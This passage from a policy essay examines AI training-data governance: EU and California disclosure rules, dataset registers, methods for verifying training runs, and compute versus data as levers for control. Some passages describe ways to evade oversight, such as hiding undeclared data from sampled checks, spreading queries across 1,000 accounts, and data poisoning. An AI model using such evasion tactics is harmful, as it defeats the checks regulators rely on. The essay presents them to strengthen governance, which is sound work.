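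A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the developer's public data of the same type. A developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text can therefore leave any dataset under 300 billion tokens unnamed, including English Wikipedia, which has fewer than 10 billion. Small, specialised datasets are the least likely to be named, though they may add the most to a model.

The list of domain names has a bigger gap, because it covers only pages the provider crawled itself. If a newspaper's articles reached the provider through Common Crawl, the provider has to name Common Crawl but not the newspaper. Filtering doesn't create a new dataset under these rules either, so a provider need only outline how it chose its pages. Yet better filtering accounted for much of the progress Patel and Han measured.

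The AI Act's duty to publish a training summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not delay enforcement of this duty. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can penalise a badly completed summary, but it will not check whether a developer used a particular work.

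### What companies have published

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only four summaries, none from the largest AI companies, plus a similar document from Microsoft (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). OpenAI and Google had published brief descriptions with GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* judged that these fell far short of the template. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before enforcement began.

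The AI Accountability Lab has since found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. Some of those models may not be in breach, because one summary can cover several versions of a model.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one dataset, Common Crawl. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Where the template calls for domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as patent repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals", so a publisher could not tell whether its site was included. OpenAI answered the template's yes-or-no question about commercial data licensing by adding a third box, "Other", and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives. The lab graded the summary C+ for transparency and D+ for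 usefulness.

Apertus, an open model family from the Swiss AI Initiative, did much better, with an A and an A+. Its developers filled in every field and marked those that did not apply. But a good grade shows only how well a provider followed the template, and the public may still learn little. The image company Bria got a B+ and an A for a model trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. An illustrator can learn that Bria licensed its training images but not whose they were.

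### California's law and the case against it

California's AB 2013 has required a similar disclosure since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since 2022, but exempts security, aircraft and some defence systems. The text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics. Developers must give the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of data points (a range is enough), the collection period and the dates of first use. They must also disclose whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, whether they bought or licensed it, how they cleaned it, and whether they used synthetic data. They don't have to list websites or individual works.

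An earlier draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered in April 2024, would have required a description of each dataset, including sample values and the dates of first and last use. Repeating these descriptions with each new model would have shown outsiders how long developers keep a dataset in use. The final law requires only a summary of the datasets and the date of first use.

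According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), OpenAI's Californian disclosure dates the start of its data collection to around 2018. OpenAI's European summary, however, gives a crawling period that begins in about March 2013. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the earlier date probably refers to pages someone else collected. If so, a model released in September 2026 was trained partly on pages crawled 13 years earlier.

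Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. It argues that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that the law is vague and compels speech, in breach of the First Amendment. California replies that the required disclosures are factual statements about a product, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal.

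Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that the case could weaken other disclosure laws too.

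xAI's objection is stronger against a detailed law than against this one. A list of chosen sources could help a rival, but it is hard to see what a competitor would gain from learning that xAI used public internet data.

### The duty stays with the model

Both laws put the duty on whoever offers a model or AI system, so a company that only assembles and distributes datasets has no duty under either. Neither law requires a record to accompany the data to its next holder. The summaries are scattered across company websites, and Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, which tries to compile them, notes that no single registry exists.

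The European rules do link a modified model to the original. A company that modifies somebody else's model reports only the data it added and refers readers to the original model's summary. This doesn't work if the original model has no summary. Hugging Face, for example, built SmolLM3 on an earlier model and gave no details of that model's training data.

Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' records shows how little provenance information these rules could preserve. If Google trains a model on the emails and treats the purchase as licensed data, its training-data summary might contain only a tick beside "text". If it treats them as other private data, it would have to name them, because the sale is public knowledge. Either way, a later buyer of the same files would receive no record of where they came from or what Google had removed.

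### Registering the datasets

The alternative is to register datasets. Each would have a permanent identifier, a record and a list of the datasets it was built from, and developers would cite the identifiers in their summaries. When LAION withdrew its image collection in 2023, such a register could have shown which later datasets drew on it and which models had trained on it, where developers had declared this. It would not have identified people who downloaded the links privately.

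The closest precedents require companies to register. California already makes data brokers register, and a 2024 bill, AB 3204, would have required organisations that train AI on personal information to do the same. With such a register, a regulator would know whom to ask about a dataset, but not where it had gone.

A public register would worry developers even more than a summary does, because they compete partly on their choice of sources. A confidential register, open only to regulators and courts, would reveal less, but authors couldn't use it to search for their own work. The Commission's notice suggests a compromise in which providers voluntarily answer individual requests about whether they crawled a particular domain.

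Recording a dataset's provenance takes less work when the dataset is created than it does later. Mahari and colleagues' volunteers had to read roughly 500 papers to reconstruct the sources of 1,858 datasets, and Hugging Face alone holds tens of thousands. A dataset's creator could fill in the same fields in minutes. A register could also reduce the work by starting with the small share of datasets that account for most downloads, although it would then miss rarely downloaded datasets with dangerous contents.

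A register could handle collections that change over time, such as Common Crawl, by storing a fingerprint of each dated release. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing one letter of the file changes it. Nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint, so a developer could also register a private dataset without revealing it. Reinforcement learning is harder to record because the model's attempts may never exist as a finished dataset, so it would make more sense to register each version of the training environment.

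### Checking that a declaration is true

A fingerprint can prove that a developer held a file, but not that the developer trained on it or used no other data. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) noted that developers typically made general claims about their data that nobody could verify. The claims in the published summaries are still general and unverifiable.

One way to verify a developer's claim about its training data is to repeat part of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a method in which the developer hands over copies of the weights saved at intervals, along with a list of the data used between them. The checker starts from one copy, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next copy. The saved copies must go back to the random starting weights, or the developer could train on undeclared data first and submit only the later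 part of the run.

Repeating everything would cost as much as the original training, so the checker has to sample. If a developer hid undeclared data in a share *s* of the intervals and the checker repeats *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

Suppose a run has 10,000 intervals and 100 of them contain undeclared data. Repeating 100 intervals takes 1% of the original compute and has a 63% chance of catching the developer. If only one interval contains undeclared data, the chance is 1%. The check would therefore work much better against a large pirated library than against a small file of dangerous laboratory results.

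Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed checks that repeat less of the training. One uses the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen. If the loss on the listed passages fell by 0.05 during an interval and the loss on similar unlisted passages fell by only 0.01, the model probably trained on the listed ones. A listed passage whose loss fell no more than that of the unlisted ones is suspect. The developer also commits in advance to the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, so it cannot try many seeds until a false record looks right. These checks caught every known attack on the earlier method.

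The developer still has to show somebody its weights and data, which companies resist for the reasons xAI gave in court. Cryptography could in principle remove that obstacle by proving that training followed the rules without revealing either. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues did this in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), but their system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. Checking a model by repeating its training is also difficult, because different types of chip round numbers differently and the results drift from the original. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the drift for models of up to 117 million weights. Leading models are far larger than the models in either paper.

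### When a model writes the data

Even a verified record may not show where synthetic data originally came from. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text, images, audio and video generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed "internal and third-party models". To trace that material, a reader has to find the summaries of the named models, which also describe mostly broad categories, and has no way to look up the unnamed ones.

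Suppose a developer has a model rewrite a novelist's book as 5,000 questions and answers. A search for the original sentences would find nothing because none remain, and a check on the training run would confirm only that the developer used the questions and answers. But Wang and colleagues found that rewording does not necessarily remove a passage's influence, so the book can still affect the model. The European template also distinguishes using a model to "clean or enrich" data from generating synthetic data. It is unclear which category covers rewriting a web page, and a developer has an incentive to call it cleaning.

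Licences get lost in the same way. Mahari and colleagues found that about 45% of the datasets restricted to non-commercial or academic use contained model-generated text, and that the restriction often came from OpenAI's terms. Someone can remove the restriction in two steps, by training a new model on such a dataset and then publishing the model's output without a licence.

Developers could preserve the provenance of each synthetic document by storing it with the name of the model that generated it, the instructions the model received and the source passages. They would have to record these details when they generate the text, because they may retire the model within a year or two.

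## Where does oversight have the most leverage?

Rules on provenance, deletion and access regulate data, but governments can also regulate the chips that train a model, the model's weights, or the service that customers use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the inputs and outputs of AI training and concludes that computing power is the easiest to govern, with data rated much lower.

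### Four properties of a governable input

Sastry and colleagues looked for four properties in an input. It is detectable if outsiders can notice that someone has it, excludable if its owner can stop others from using it, and quantifiable if officials can measure how much someone has. Its supply chain is concentrated if a few firms control an essential step.

Compute gives oversight leverage because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because few companies supply it. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and it needs a large building, permits and a power connection. A chip that is busy with one customer's work can't do another's, and whoever holds it can cut a customer off. Officials can count chips and look up their speed. In 2024 the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines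 that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

| Property | Compute | Data | Trained weights | Service sold through an API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | High |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings in the first three columns are judgements by Sastry and colleagues, who argue for compute governance. They did not rate deployed services, so the last column is a rough estimate. A company has to make its service visible to attract customers, and it can close an account within minutes. It can count requests precisely, but the count is little help in judging how harmful they are. The estimate doesn't apply to someone who downloads open weights and runs them privately. Such a user is about as hard to detect as the weights themselves.

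Data offers little leverage for oversight, mainly because it is easy to copy and hide. The 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 would take up roughly 60 terabytes as plain text, which fits on a few hard drives. Token counts are also a poor measure of how useful data is, since a million tokens of expert answers may matter more than a billion from the web. And anyone who writes, photographs or measures something can supply data, so there is no single supplier to oversee, as there is with ASML for the most advanced chipmaking machines.

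These ratings describe finished data. Before data is finished, it may sit in one laboratory or pass through one broker, and a regulator has a much better chance of controlling it then.

### The case for watching data

Many rules for powerful AI are based on the size of the training run. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker et al., 2024) objects that small models can match large ones in a narrow area if they are trained on the right data.

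Their main example is a test in which a model has to outline the object in a photograph that matches a phrase. PaliGemma, a general model with 3 billion weights, scored 73.4, while the specialised UniLSeg scored 81.7 with 170 million. This shows that size is a poor guide to narrow abilities, but it doesn't show that data made the difference, because the two models also have different designs. Sastry and colleagues accept the general point and list specialised models that need little compute as a weakness of their own approach.

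Gupta and colleagues add that regulating training data is practical because laws already cover classified documents, personal information and images of child abuse. A regulator could apply these laws to training data without first defining a "frontier" model. They also argue that rare material matters out of proportion to its volume, because models tend to memorise unusual examples. They concede that their case would need revisiting if models learned to generalise from almost no data.

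Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, propose five measures:

- hidden markers that let data producers detect unauthorised use
- filters that remove malicious content before training
- mandatory reports on datasets
- better security for datasets and for the programs that generate data
- identity checks on the customers of data vendors

They acknowledge that synthetic data and more data-efficient training both weaken these controls.

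### Three routes to the same ability

Suppose a government is worried about models that can find exploitable flaws in the software that runs power stations. A large company might develop this ability by training a general model with 10²⁶ operations. A small group might instead fine-tune an open model with 8 billion weights on 200,000 answers from a leading chatbot, each about 2,000 tokens long. Another group might fine-tune the same model by making four passes through a private archive of 100,000 repair records, each about 1,000 tokens long.

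Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so either small run needs

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁸) ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

This is about 13 hours of work for one high-end chip and about 1/500,000 of the EU's threshold. Even pretraining the open model might not have crossed that threshold, since training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations.

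| Would this control reveal the project? | Very large run | Small run on a chatbot's answers | Small run on the repair archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering large chip clusters | Yes | No | No |
| Reporting runs above 10²⁵ operations | Yes | No | No |
| Monitoring by the chatbot's owner | Does not apply | Possibly | Does not apply |
| Identity checks by whoever holds the archive | Does not apply | No | Yes, unless a copy has leaked |
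| Testing models before public release | Yes | Only if the group releases its model | Only if the group releases its model |

Whether oversight of chip clusters works depends on how a government writes the rule. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that a developer could arrange its hardware to avoid registration. He recommends thresholds for a cluster's computing speed, memory, or both.

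The chatbot's owner might notice 200,000 technical questions from one account in a week. If the group spread them over 1,000 accounts, each account would send only 200, which would look like ordinary use. If the group collected the answers from an open model on its own machines, no outside owner would see the questions.

The small runs may also produce a worse model than the large one. A model trained on another's answers can pick up its style without all of its skill, and 100,000 records may not be enough. But if the archive contains the missing knowledge, whoever controls access to it is probably the only one who can stop that group.

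A developer can also skip training and connect the archive to a model as a searchable database. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) calls this an "asset gain" and argues that rules focused on the base model miss it. Its other examples of gains that such rules miss are giving a model more compute while it works and surrounding it with better software. The paper recommends also regulating whole systems, companies, AI agents and cloud providers. In the power station example, the developer would be only a modest customer of a cloud provider, so control over the archive would again matter most.

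### Where data passes through few hands

A dataset is easiest to restrict when it has just been produced, because the laboratory that made it holds the only copy. That is the reason for grading pathogen data by hazard before scientists collect it. The laboratory can also insert what Hausenloy and colleagues call a canary token, such as a string of 32 random characters. If a model can complete the string, it almost certainly trained on the file or a copy. However, a canary reveals misuse only afterwards, and a thief who finds it can delete it.

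After release, oversight has the most leverage at the large hosting sites. A site such as Hugging Face can log downloads, remove datasets and require people to identify themselves. Because use is concentrated on a few sites, rules for those sites would reach most ordinary users. The rules would do much less to control a small dangerous file, which people can send to one another directly.

Crawling is another point of leverage, because a single company can affect millions of sites. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, handles more than 20% of the web. Since July 2025 it has blocked AI training crawlers by default on domains new to its service. Unlike a robots.txt file, a network block doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that in June 2026 training accounted for 52% of crawler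 requests whose purpose the company could identify, up from 22% in spring 2025.

According to The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026), Cloudflare's defaults for new sites changed again on 15 September. They now allow search engines but, on pages with advertising, block AI agents and training crawlers, including those that also serve search. Google uses such a mixed crawler, and Weiss and colleagues complain that publishers can't refuse its AI uses without risking their place in Google's search results. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it has an interest in describing the problem as urgent.

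Defaults matter because most site owners never make a choice. Roughly 75% of the news publishers studied in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point, but fewer than 10% of top retailers blocked AI crawlers. Among ordinary websites, *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found opt-outs on only about 1.3% of the sites its scanner could reach.

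Blocking AI crawlers doesn't remove a site's pages that Common Crawl has already copied. The developers of the open Apertus models checked which sites now block AI crawlers and deleted those sites' pages from all the older crawls too (*Apertus*, 2025). Other developers can do the same, but for most of them it is voluntary.

Firms that sell expert data and training environments are a promising control point for newer kinds of data. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake, like Mercor, sells expert labour. Sacra's *Competitors Bundling Environments and Labor* reports that Handshake, Mercor, Turing and Scale now also sell environments. These vendors know what each customer has ordered, so a law could require them to verify customers and report certain orders, much as banks report suspicious payments. Leading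 developers could avoid the rule by hiring experts directly, but a small group would find that harder.

Vendors also concentrate the risk of a leak. Meta paused its work with Mercor after attackers breached the vendor through a corrupted version of LiteLLM, a free software library. The attackers may have taken details of how several leading companies train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. If regulators made vendors keep more records about sensitive orders, those records would also be worth stealing.

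### When contributors withhold data together

The people who produce data can also put pressure on developers. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways. In a data strike, people stop supplying data or delete what they have supplied. In data poisoning, they supply misleading data. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor.

Small data strikes achieve little against a company that already has plenty of data. On the loss curves that Kim and colleagues fitted for language models, the reducible part of the loss is inversely proportional to the amount of text raised to the power 0.235, so removing 20% of the text would raise it by only about 5%, and removing half would raise it by about 18%. The same diminishing returns make helping a competitor more effective. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of a system's users could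 bring a rival to around 80% of the best performance it could reach with everyone's data.

Poisoning less than 1% of a training set can alter how some classifiers behave. But if the company detects and deletes the bad data, the effect is the same as a strike. Poisoning may also be illegal, and it can harm other users. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) reports that some fan fiction writers have tried both methods, taking down public stories or writing sexually explicit ones to spoil the training data.

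In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) effectively tested a large data strike. They took FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web dataset, and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from each version. The average score across ten tests of general knowledge was 42.5 with the full dataset and 42.8 without those sites. It was 42.6 when they also removed 1,158 news publishers, another 4% of the text.

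Fan and colleagues suggest that leaving out news publishers had so little effect because other sites republish their articles and report the same facts. The small effect is discouraging for anyone hoping to change a developer's behaviour by withdrawing ordinary web pages. The result may, however, understate the loss to much larger models, which can absorb rarer facts. Models trained without the blocked sites were worse at answering questions based on tables and lists and at resisting false claims. Medical knowledge also declined noticeably when the researchers left out the medical publishers that had opted out.

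Specialists have more leverage than the general public, and they have the most before they write anything. A doctor can refuse to write new examples, but when a newspaper blocks crawlers, years of its old articles are still in circulation. Deleting data after training is even less effective unless the law also covers the model's weights, as the US Federal Trade Commission's orders did.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that producers bargain collectively with AI companies over price, limits on how the companies use the data, and duties to report that use. Producers could then do part of a regulator's job. Governments would have to clarify that competition law allows such alliances. Members would also have to care enough about safety to give up some money for it, and a group formed mainly to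 raise fees might not.

### Durability against leakage

The longer a dataset stays useful, the more there is to gain from protecting it and the more time there is for somebody to leak it. Suppose a dangerous dataset stays useful for *L* years and has a chance *h* of leaking in each year. The expected number of years that it gets through without a leak is

(1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + … + (1 − *h*)ᴸ.

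| Yearly chance of a leak | Useful for 2 years | Useful for 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 years | 4.0 years |
| 5% | 1.9 years | 12.2 years |

Better security adds less than six months of protection for the short-lived data and about eight years for the lasting data. So it makes sense to spend the most on securing data that will stay useful longest, such as measurements of how proteins or viruses work. Even then, a 5% yearly risk means a 64% chance of a leak within 20 years. If a dataset is already public when controls begin, they are expected to add no protection, however long the data stays useful.

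*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for data in general. Because data goes stale and its owners can only partly exclude others from using it, the paper recommends time-limited rights and rules on what people infer from data rather than on collecting it. That seems sensible for shopping records or news, but less convincing for laboratory measurements that will be just as accurate in 20 years.

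Falling compute requirements also make compute thresholds less effective, which strengthens the case for controlling data. At Epoch AI's rate of 2.5-fold a year, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. AI systems now do some of the research that lowers these requirements, as the Qiushi Engine did in the BabyLM contest. If they doubled the pace, the same fall would take about 15 months. A compute threshold might still catch the first company to reach a new ability, but those that follow would soon fall below it. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) also argues that cheaper models will catch up, but on the grounds that the largest models gain less and less from extra compute. It suggests data, algorithms and research breakthroughs as other possible targets for regulation.

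Faster research also weakens control over data, because better algorithms get more out of the data an attacker already has and models can generate more. Thakur and Hausenloy, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, warn that synthetic data may undermine the governance of both data and compute. Models can write new programming exercises, but measurements of a new virus variant require a laboratory or a very accurate simulation. Restrictions on web text and programming exercises are therefore likely to lose their effect sooner than restrictions on experimental results.

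Compute still matters after training. Sastry and colleagues cite pre-2024 estimates from companies such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services that running finished models accounts for 80–90% of machine-learning workloads. Running thousands of copies of a model at once takes many chips, even if the model was cheap to train. Cloud providers could notice an operation of that size, but not one person running a small model on a single machine.
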